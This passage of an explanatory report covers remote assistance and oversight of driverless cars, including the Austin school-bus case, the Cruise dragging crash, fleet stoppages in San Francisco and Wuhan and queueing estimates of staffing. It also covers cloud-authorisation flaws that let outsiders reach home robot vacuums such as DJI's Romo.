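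The method also needs enough honest robots to set the group's estimate. If five of the eight robots reported the same false value, the three honest ones would look like outliers and lose their tokens. A false report with a small enough error also passes the test, although it moves the average only slightly. Running out of tokens stops a robot's reports but not its movement, so somebody still has to go and switch it off if it is blocking a fire exit.

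## Driverless cars and remote assistance, 2017 to 2026

Remote staff can advise a robotaxi, but its driving software determines whether to follow the advice, whereas a warehouse robot generally carries out a valid order if it can. The need for such advice grew after 2017, when Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, began testing cars on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. Until then, a safety driver could deal with situations the software could not handle. Without one, the person who helps may be in another state or country. In 2026, about half of Waymo's remote agents were in the Philippines.

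Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from seven companies' replies to 14 questions that Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent them in early 2026. He released the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Aurora runs driverless lorries, while most of the others run or test robotaxis.

### How a car gets help

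Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The software can't determine which lane they close, so it sends a question to a remote assistance centre. An agent there sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. She answers by indicating the closed lane. In harder cases she can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to evaluate.

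The car's software keeps working on a request while the remote agent looks at the scene. Waymo claims in its letter to Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent answers. When an agent does answer, it takes seconds on average, including the time spent studying the scene. The agent then returns to a pool of agents and may next help a different car.

Before acting on a remote assistant's answer, the car checks it against what its sensors now detect. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. The car may also stop despite the advice, and if it can't start again, Waymo sends someone to fetch it.

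Other companies divide the work slightly differently. A Motional car stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent, who can approve it or replace it, for instance with two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents have no access to the steering or brakes, but they can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved driving behaviour that it would not make alone.

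If no answer comes, Aurora's lorries are meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A Waymo car that loses its connection should keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

The companies also describe checks on who is giving the advice. May Mobility requires certificates at both ends of the connection, and its system blocks expired or unauthorised commands. A Waymo agent's account includes only the tools she has passed tests to use. Aurora argues that an intruder couldn't drive its lorries remotely because they accept no remote steering or braking. This limits the possible damage, but an intruder who reached the assistance channel might still send bad advice.

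### Advice and driving

Waymo told Markey that its agents never drive the cars, but one tool lets them do something close to driving. If a car has stopped on a fast road without getting fully onto the shoulder, a member of Waymo's Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph (3 km/h). The car travels a short distance at fixed steering angles until it is out of the traffic lane. The team consists of senior agents in the United States who also handle collisions and talk to the police. As of February 2026, they had used the tool only in training.

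Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, lets its remote operators drive a car only after every other measure has failed. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when they take over, and its software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Another passage of Tesla's letter requires the car to be stationary first. The software also checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the car. Tesla says this arrangement lets a car stuck in a bad position move without waiting for an employee or a first responder to reach it.

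Under SAE International's definitions, a Tesla operator who does this is a remote driver, even if only for a few metres. Waymo's tool is harder to classify because the agent starts the movement but cannot steer freely. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, audited its remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that the programme followed the AVSC's guidelines.

Sometimes a person still has to get into a driverless car to move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to do this with a Waymo car. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

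### What half a second means

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the one-way delays that companies reported between car and agent. A question and its answer therefore take about twice as long, plus the agent's thinking time.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
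| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

A remote assistance agent in the Philippines sees the scene a quarter of a second late, and her reply takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. In that half second, a car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres a second) covers 5.6 metres.

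distance during the round trip = 11.2 × 0.5 = 5.6 m

If a remote assistant were driving and had to brake for a child, the delay would add 5.6 metres, more than the length of the car, to the distance the car covered during her reaction time. From a US centre, it would add 3.4 metres. Tesla has not published its delay, but at its limit of 10 mph a half-second round trip would add 2.2 metres, which is a good reason for the limit.

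When the agent only gives advice, their thinking time matters more than the network delay. If they take five seconds to answer, a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres, and the network delay adds a tenth to that distance. The software therefore has to check the scene again when the answer arrives, however fast the connection. Markey's office warns that every millisecond counts when a car is suddenly in danger, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo says its requests for help aren't designed for avoiding collisions, which the car must do by itself.

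Waymo and Markey also disagree about how much distance adds to the delay. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters much more, citing its centres in Arizona and Michigan, which are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to Manila. Distance could therefore explain around half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

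### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would not act on dangerous advice. A January 2026 case in Austin casts doubt on that claim. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street, a road with two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, the folding signs that tell other drivers to stop. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to wait on such a road.

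An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

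The agent's mistake is still unexplained. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. A delay of about 150 milliseconds is also unlikely to explain the mistake if the lights were flashing the whole time.

The car's failure to reject the answer is easier to understand. When an agent proposes a path, the software can check it against what the sensors detect and refuse if a cyclist is in the way. In Austin, the software had asked for help with the fact the agent supplied, so it had less basis for overruling her. The car is probably least able to reject advice when it most needs to. The companies' claim may hold for a path that leads into an obstacle, but it did not hold for a wrong answer about a traffic signal.

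One remedy would be for the software to obey a "Yes" at once but, after a "No", either require a second agent to confirm the answer or keep the car stopped until the bus drives off. A mistaken "Yes" only makes the car wait briefly, while a mistaken "No" can send it past children who are crossing the road. A second agent would help less if the camera picture was misleading, because both agents might make the same mistake.

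Waymo's cars had done this before. In December 2025, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. The report describes cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again too early. Waymo had updated the software on 17 November, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

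In September 2026 the NTSB's account of the Austin case was still marked preliminary, and the agency had not determined a probable cause. In November NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the software fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

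### Cruise and the minimal risk condition

The minimal risk condition, the stopped or parked state described earlier, can be less safe than its name suggests. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce crash risk, not necessarily to the lowest possible level, and that getting to the stopping place can itself be dangerous.

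On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. He recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible.

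| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the woman |
| 0.8 s before | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), then runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s after | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
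| 5.8 s after | The software detects a spinning wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s after | It stops for good |

The car could have avoided the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. After the impact, the software wrongly recorded a side collision, after which it would have been reasonable to move out of traffic. The car then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if a spinning wheel hadn't triggered a stop.

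The remote staff could not have prevented this, because the car moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, and that no car should move after a collision until its software has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. Waiting a few seconds would have delayed other drivers very little.

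The remote link let staff in Arizona see and hear what had happened. A bystander called the emergency services, but Koopman found no sign that the remote staff or anyone else at Cruise did. Rescuers used the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it still. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor, and the company's managers seem to have learned of the dragging only hours later.

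Regulators depended on Cruise for an account of what its car had done. At first, Cruise told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune (2024). A law firm that reviewed the case concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a full video in meetings with officials but had not pointed out that the car dragged her. Cruise emphasised the firm's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The recall record, *Cruise Llc*, covers 950 units and a software update to correct the cars' response to a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

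Waymo told Markey that its cars are also designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. The response to a later crash was closer to what Koopman would want. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had walked to the pavement with minor injuries, so this was a much easier case than Cruise's, and it doesn't establish that a Waymo car would recognise a person trapped beneath it.

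### Help rates and overseas staff

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its cars get human help. His office argues that the public needs the figure to judge how autonomous the cars are, especially Tesla's, which remote operators can drive. Waymo treats the figure as a trade secret and argues that the number of requests means little because the software resolves most of them without human help. It also says that requests per mile have fallen. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but it did not disclose the total number of interactions.

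Waymo's other figures are consistent with a wide range of request rates. Its cars drive about four million miles a week with about 70 agents on duty at any time, or about 340 miles per agent-hour. An agent who spent 30 seconds on each request and never paused could answer 120 an hour, or one for roughly every three miles driven, but the true rate could be far lower. Cruise confirmed to CNBC in 2023 that its cars received human help every four to five miles.

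Waymo's objection has some merit, because a request that the software resolves by itself is weak evidence that the car depends on remote agents. But the company could publish a more useful number, the share of trips in which an agent's answer changed what the car did. Markey asked for something close to this, and no company provided it.

Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents overseas. Its safety chief confirmed at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that it uses them but, as Futurism reported, declined to say how many there were or exactly where they worked. The Autopian called much of the resulting alarm needless, noting that Waymo had publicly described its remote helpers in 2024. Politicians from both parties were concerned about the overseas staff. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) names a Republican congressman, Buddy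 Carter, alongside Markey, a Democrat.

Senator Markey objects that the agents in the Philippines hold local driving licences and may not know American road rules. He also fears that hostile forces could seize an overseas centre. His letter to the companies, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), warns of "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Waymo replies that its overseas agents learn the local road rules, must requalify every six months, and leave the most complex emergencies to the US team.

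"Driver-like control" overstates what an intruder would gain if, as Waymo says in its letter, its agents cannot steer the cars. But the Austin case involved a single wrong answer from a genuine agent, and an intruder could give wrong answers to many cars. Waymo's restrictions on each account would limit the harm, as would an automatic alarm when one centre's answers start to differ from another's.

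Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, former Navy fighter pilot and former safety adviser to NHTSA, has studied remote support for driverless cars as a form of dispatch. Markey's letter made a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), an executive who also flew Navy fighters rejects this analogy, arguing that a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while a Waymo agent answers one question and moves on.

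Airline dispatchers in the United States need a federal certificate and, in normal operations, may not be scheduled for more than ten hours at a stretch. No federal standard covers remote assistants, so each company sets its own hours. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate these practices and was drafting legislation.

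## When many robots need help at once, 2022 to 2026

A remote agent who answers cars' questions one at a time can support a large fleet if the cars seldom need help at once. Since 2022, groups of robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan have stopped at the same time, leaving passengers, other drivers and sometimes ambulances stuck. The number of agents a company needs depends on how often each car asks for help, how long an answer takes, and whether one event can make hundreds of cars ask at once.

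### How many robots one person can oversee

In the early 2000s, robot researchers first estimated how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich called this number *fan-out* in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *interaction time*, which is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

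Suppose a warehouse robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes, its operator can help nine other robots for a minute each, so she can look after ten in total.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10

A person who steers a robot directly can hardly neglect it, so the fan-out is about one robot per person. Making robots more independent usually raises the fan-out, but not always. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for longer, but its operator could spend so much time writing the instructions that she would manage fewer robots.

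### Where the estimate is too high

The formula assumes an operator who never rests and always knows at once which robot needs her. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested it with simulated robots and found that their first measurements of neglect time were too high, because they had left each robot alone until it reached its goal or got stuck. People in the experiments stepped in sooner, when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it with a long task. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has to check them all, choose one and remember what it was doing before she can solve its problem.

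Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured how long robots wait for a person. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones whose missions kept changing. When a drone needed help, the average delay was 82 seconds while the operator worked on its problem, 35 seconds while she finished with another drone, and 264 seconds when she had not noticed that it needed help. The last two delays belong in the formula as waiting time.

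fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the warehouse operator can manage four robots instead of ten. In the drone experiment, the correction cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

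Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found some evidence from simulations that operator teams may also work better below full capacity.

### A queue for 3,000 cars

Robotaxi agents share one queue of requests. The following example uses Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars and the 70 or so agents it had on duty in February 2026. The request rates are illustrative.

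Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute.

agents busy = 3,000 × 1 × 1 ÷ 60 = 50

The 70 agents would be busy 71% of the time, just over the level at which performance starts to decline. If the cars' problems are unrelated, their requests spread out fairly evenly, and a car would find all 70 agents busy less than 1% of the time.

Suppose a power cut makes every car request help three times an hour, and each answer takes two minutes because the scenes are harder to judge.

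agents needed = 3,000 × 3 × 2 ÷ 60 = 300

The 70 agents can clear only 2,100 of the 9,000 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 6,900 an hour at first. It would eventually level off because waiting cars don't send new requests. If no car can move until it gets its answer, the fleet would settle with about 700 cars driving, 70 getting help and 2,230 waiting for just over an hour each. More than 1,000 cars would be waiting within 15 minutes, which leaves little time to call in extra staff.

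The 20 spare agents are enough for random variation but not for an event that affects every car. A larger fleet makes random variation easier to absorb because different cars' busy and quiet moments tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help when all the cars run the same software and meet the same problem.

Waymo's two figures work out at 43 cars per agent on duty, but that counts the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked. If moving cars average 15 mph, the fleet's four million miles a week mean that about 1,600 are moving at a time on average, or 23 per agent. Even that ratio is of little use for judging whether staffing is adequate unless Waymo also discloses how many requests for help arrive in the worst hours.

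### Cars that lose their connection

The first well-known group stoppages involved Cruise. Late on 28 June 2022, as many as 20 of its cars stopped close together in San Francisco and blocked traffic for around two hours. WIRED later reported, citing internal messages, that nearly 60 cars had lost contact with a Cruise server that night. Cruise apologised and said it had resolved the problem, but gave little public explanation. On 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach district. The company blamed music festival crowds for overloading the mobile network and promised to work on a solution.

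More agents would not have prevented either stoppage, because the agents could not reliably reach the cars. San Francisco's transport and fire officials also flagged dozens of reports of cars stopping and blocking traffic in the months before California approved a wider robotaxi service in August 2023, according to The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*.

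### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) described the resulting backlog of requests in a filing to California's utilities regulator. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reproduces the mayor's text messages, which give part of the timeline.

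| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights fail, with few problems for Waymo's cars |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still carrying passengers |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
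| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that the places he named are clear |

Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but early reports suggested a different cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that mobile networks had also failed and raised the danger of cars losing contact with their remote staff. Some cars may have lost contact. The fairly normal driving in the hours before 5 p.m. is consistent with Waymo's explanation but doesn't prove it.

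Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Several reports, including an account of a later city hearing by SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, mistakenly described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, though one car can stop several times. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. Waymo says the cars drove away by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases, of which SFCTA counted 63 and Waymo 62. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, so most crossings evidently went well.

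A small share of failures still obstructed the emergency services. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited 53 minutes on hold. The power cut had therefore overloaded two channels at once, the one that carried the cars' requests for help and the hotline the city could use to ask Waymo to move them.

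Some stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first. Agents who answer each request separately may not see which car is blocking the others.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives every car there more information and reduces the number of requests. At the hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative could not say how many people it had added.

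### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Many of the cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides.

A passenger in one car saw a message on its screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, 2026). Another passenger sat in a car on the Third Ring Road for nearly two hours while lorries drove past, and filmed the car's help line repeatedly hanging up on him (City News Service, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis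 Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic. Police reported no injuries, although Wang mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

Police blamed a suspected system failure. The timing suggests that the cars shared a faulty component, possibly a central server, a network connection or a piece of software. Baidu does not appear to have published the cause or said what it changed, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has fixed the problem. China suspended new robotaxi licences the following month, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

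San Francisco's cars mostly needed answers, whereas Wuhan's seem to have needed people to come and move them. In-person help is even harder to increase quickly. If a company had 20 road crews and each took half an hour per car, including the drive through blocked streets, clearing 100 cars would take two and a half hours. Stopping in better places would have reduced the danger in the meantime, but a car would need enough independent computing power to reach the shoulder after its main driving system fails.

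### Fireworks and floods

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, after fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures blocked them, and some waited so long that their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* gives a higher but vague figure. Roadside staff and tow trucks removed the cars. Waymo said it was working on its response to major traffic disruptions. According to Jin, the city now uses *geofences*, boundaries on a digital map, to keep robotaxis away from large events.

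Heavy rain caused the next stoppage, on 18 November. Several cars blocked flooded intersections, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. until the weather improved, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May to update their software after one drove into a flooded road in Texas. A car that is more cautious around water is less likely to endanger its passenger, but it may stop more often, and a storm can make many cars stop on the same morning.

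### More staff, fewer requests or a manual override

Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Cummings wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help if cars can still communicate and are waiting for answers. A company can also borrow agents who normally help cars in other cities. Suppose a power cut affects only 829 of the illustrative fleet's 3,000 cars, the same number that passed through San Francisco's blackout area. Those cars would need 83 agents and the other 2,171 would need 36. The total of 119 is far fewer than 300 but still more than the 70 on duty. Keeping so many people idle for a rare emergency is expensive, so a company would probably train other employees to step in. They would need regular practice and would have to start within minutes.

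Cutting the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars in this example asked for help once every two hours during the power cut instead of three times an hour, the company would again need only 50 agents, even with two-minute answers. Marking a blackout on the map also reduces requests, because one person's decision can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. But a mistake in that decision also affects hundreds of cars, so the marking should cover a limited area and expire unless somebody renews it.

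Cars that request help less often have to handle more situations correctly by themselves. During a power cut, police officers may direct traffic by hand, and a car that treats the junction as a four-way stop could drive against their signals. Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 partly because of problems at manually controlled junctions, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

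A company can also reduce requests for help by taking cars off the road early. Koopman called the December stoppage an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo waited almost an hour after requests surged before doing so. An automatic limit on new trips, triggered by the length of the queue, would not depend on a manager recognising the emergency in time. It would leave some people without a ride, which seems minor compared with blocking an ambulance, but it would not help cars that were already stuck.

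Those cars need a manual override so that somebody on the spot can move them. San Francisco's emergency crews moved two Waymo cars by hand during the power cut. The fire department's deputy chief of operations told the hearing that his crews could not always reach the company by phone, and that when they did, remote staff sometimes could not move the car. City officials object to making emergency crews into "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agrees that the city relies on them too much, but a fire crew behind a stalled car can't wait for a tow truck.

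An override that lets someone drive the car needs stricter access checks than a stop button, because a thief could use it. The car could accept a physical key or a temporary code that it can check without a network connection. It could also limit its speed and record who took control. If every fire engine carried the same key, one stolen key would give access to the whole fleet. An override also doesn't help if the fault has disabled the steering or brakes, and a robotaxi built without a steering wheel would need some other controls.

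## Home robots and the maker's cloud, 2020 to 2026

Robotaxi companies generally run the cars they command. A household robot belongs to its buyer, but many of its commands still pass through servers the maker runs. Between 2024 and 2026, outsiders found several ways to reach robots in other people's homes, some through those servers and some through access a maker had kept for its own technicians.

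### From the sofa to the server

When someone taps "clean" in a robot vacuum's phone app, the phone often sends the command over the internet to the maker's server, perhaps on another continent, and the server passes it to the vacuum. This happens even when the phone and the vacuum are on the same Wi-Fi network and could connect directly.

Robot vacuums take commands through the maker's server mainly because customers expect the app to work when they are out, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed thousands of them*. A home router normally blocks connections that start outside, so a phone in another town cannot connect directly to the vacuum. Instead, the vacuum connects to the maker's server and keeps the connection open, and the server sends commands back along it. A maker that has built this route has little reason to build a second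 one for owners who are at home.

The server usually includes a message broker, like the ones that carry orders to warehouse robots. As in ROS, programs publish and subscribe to topics, which here have labels such as "vacuum A, commands". A program can subscribe with a *wildcard*, a pattern that covers many topics at once. This is useful for the maker's monitoring software, but few other programs need it.

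To decide what to allow, the broker needs an identity for each client, a record of who owns which robot, and a list of the topics that each client may publish to or read. The identity may be a certificate stored in the robot or a token that the app receives when the owner signs in.

### Two owners and two vacuums

Ana owns vacuum A, and Tomás owns vacuum B of the same model. Ana signs in and receives a genuine token. The table compares a broker that checks only the token with one that also looks up who owns the vacuum.

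| Ana's request | Broker that checks identity only | Broker that also checks ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Start vacuum A | Allows | Allows |
| Start vacuum B | Allows | Refuses |
| Read vacuum B's floor plan | Allows | Refuses |
| Read every vacuum's reports | Allows | Refuses |

Ana can start vacuum B without a stolen password or forged message. Encryption doesn't help Tomás, because it protects the connections from Ana to the broker and from the broker to his vacuum, but the broker can read the messages in between and passes them to any client it permits. Ordinary testing could miss the fault, because the maker's own app requests only its user's robot, and the fault shows up when somebody writes a different app.

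Vacuum A should have fewer rights than Ana. It needs to read its own commands and publish its own reports, but not to command other vacuums. If a vacuum's certificate allows more than that, anyone who buys a vacuum and extracts its certificate gets those extra rights too.

Ownership also changes. If Ana sells vacuum A to Tomás, the broker must start refusing her token that day, so it has to check a current ownership record rather than a permission set at the factory.

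### Robots seen, reachable and commanded

Someone who finds such a fault can count the robots that appear on the broker, but proving that all of them would accept commands is harder because the test would intrude on thousands of strangers. The headline figures from 2026 therefore describe different things.

| Fleet | Robots seen | Robots reachable | Robots commanded in reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
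| DJI Romo vacuums | About 6,700 devices in nine minutes | Roughly 7,000, by the finder's account | The finder's own, and a test with a friend |
| Shark vacuums | 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region | Perhaps 673,816, which gave a relevant reply | Units the finder had bought |
| Yarbo yard robots | Over 11,000 | All of them, by the finder's account | At least two |
| Energize Lab companions | About 68,000 | All of them, by the finder's account | At least a reporter's robot and the finder's tests |

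### Ecovacs and the Romo

In 2024, attackers took over Ecovacs vacuums and used them to spy on owners, shout slurs at them and harass their dogs, according to PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots*. The total number of victims is unknown. Ecovacs blamed reused passwords and promised a security update. But researchers had already warned that only the phone app checked the PIN protecting the camera, so someone using another program could bypass it. The TUG hospital robot's login page had the same weakness.

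Ecovacs vacuums could also be hacked over Bluetooth, without going through the cloud. An October 2024 press report, copied to a mailing list as *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio*, describes a test on an Ecovacs X2 in its owner's office kitchen. A researcher explained that the Bluetooth connection could give an intruder access to the onboard computer and, through it, the camera and microphone.

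Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company and is not a security professional, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation gamepad. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers, then built his own app. According to Fortune (2026), the token for his one vacuum gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. DJI's broker worked like the first one in Ana's example. It had no permissions for individual topics, according to DroneXL (2026), so any genuine client could read the whole fleet's traffic.

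On 10 February 2026 a reporter at The Verge gave Azdoufal the serial number of a colleague's Romo. He could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the home. DJI had already blocked remote driving and access to the colleague's camera, so The Verge saw that data was exposed but relied on Azdoufal's account for much of the rest. The reporter also watched him open the camera on his own vacuum without its PIN.

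DJI confirmed what it called "a backend permission validation issue". It said an internal review had found the issue in late January. It also said it released a first patch on 8 February and a second on 10 February, which reached the servers the first had missed. About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that the issue was resolved. Azdoufal lost access by the next morning. He doubts that DJI found the issue by itself.

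DJI said unauthorised viewing was "extremely rare" and that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "a handful of potential exceptions". Only DJI has the logs needed to check this. It also said that the Romo encrypts its traffic and that the company stores the data on American servers. Neither point addresses the missing ownership check, and Azdoufal reached devices in several regions from Barcelona. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, said that using an American server doesn't prevent DJI's staff in China from reading the data. This was a sensitive matter for DJI because the US had already restricted its new drones.

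DJI later paid a $30,000 reward but did not make clear which finding had earned it, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. Azdoufal said in February that other faults remained, including the PIN bypass. DJI promised to fix them within weeks.

### A certificate with too many rights

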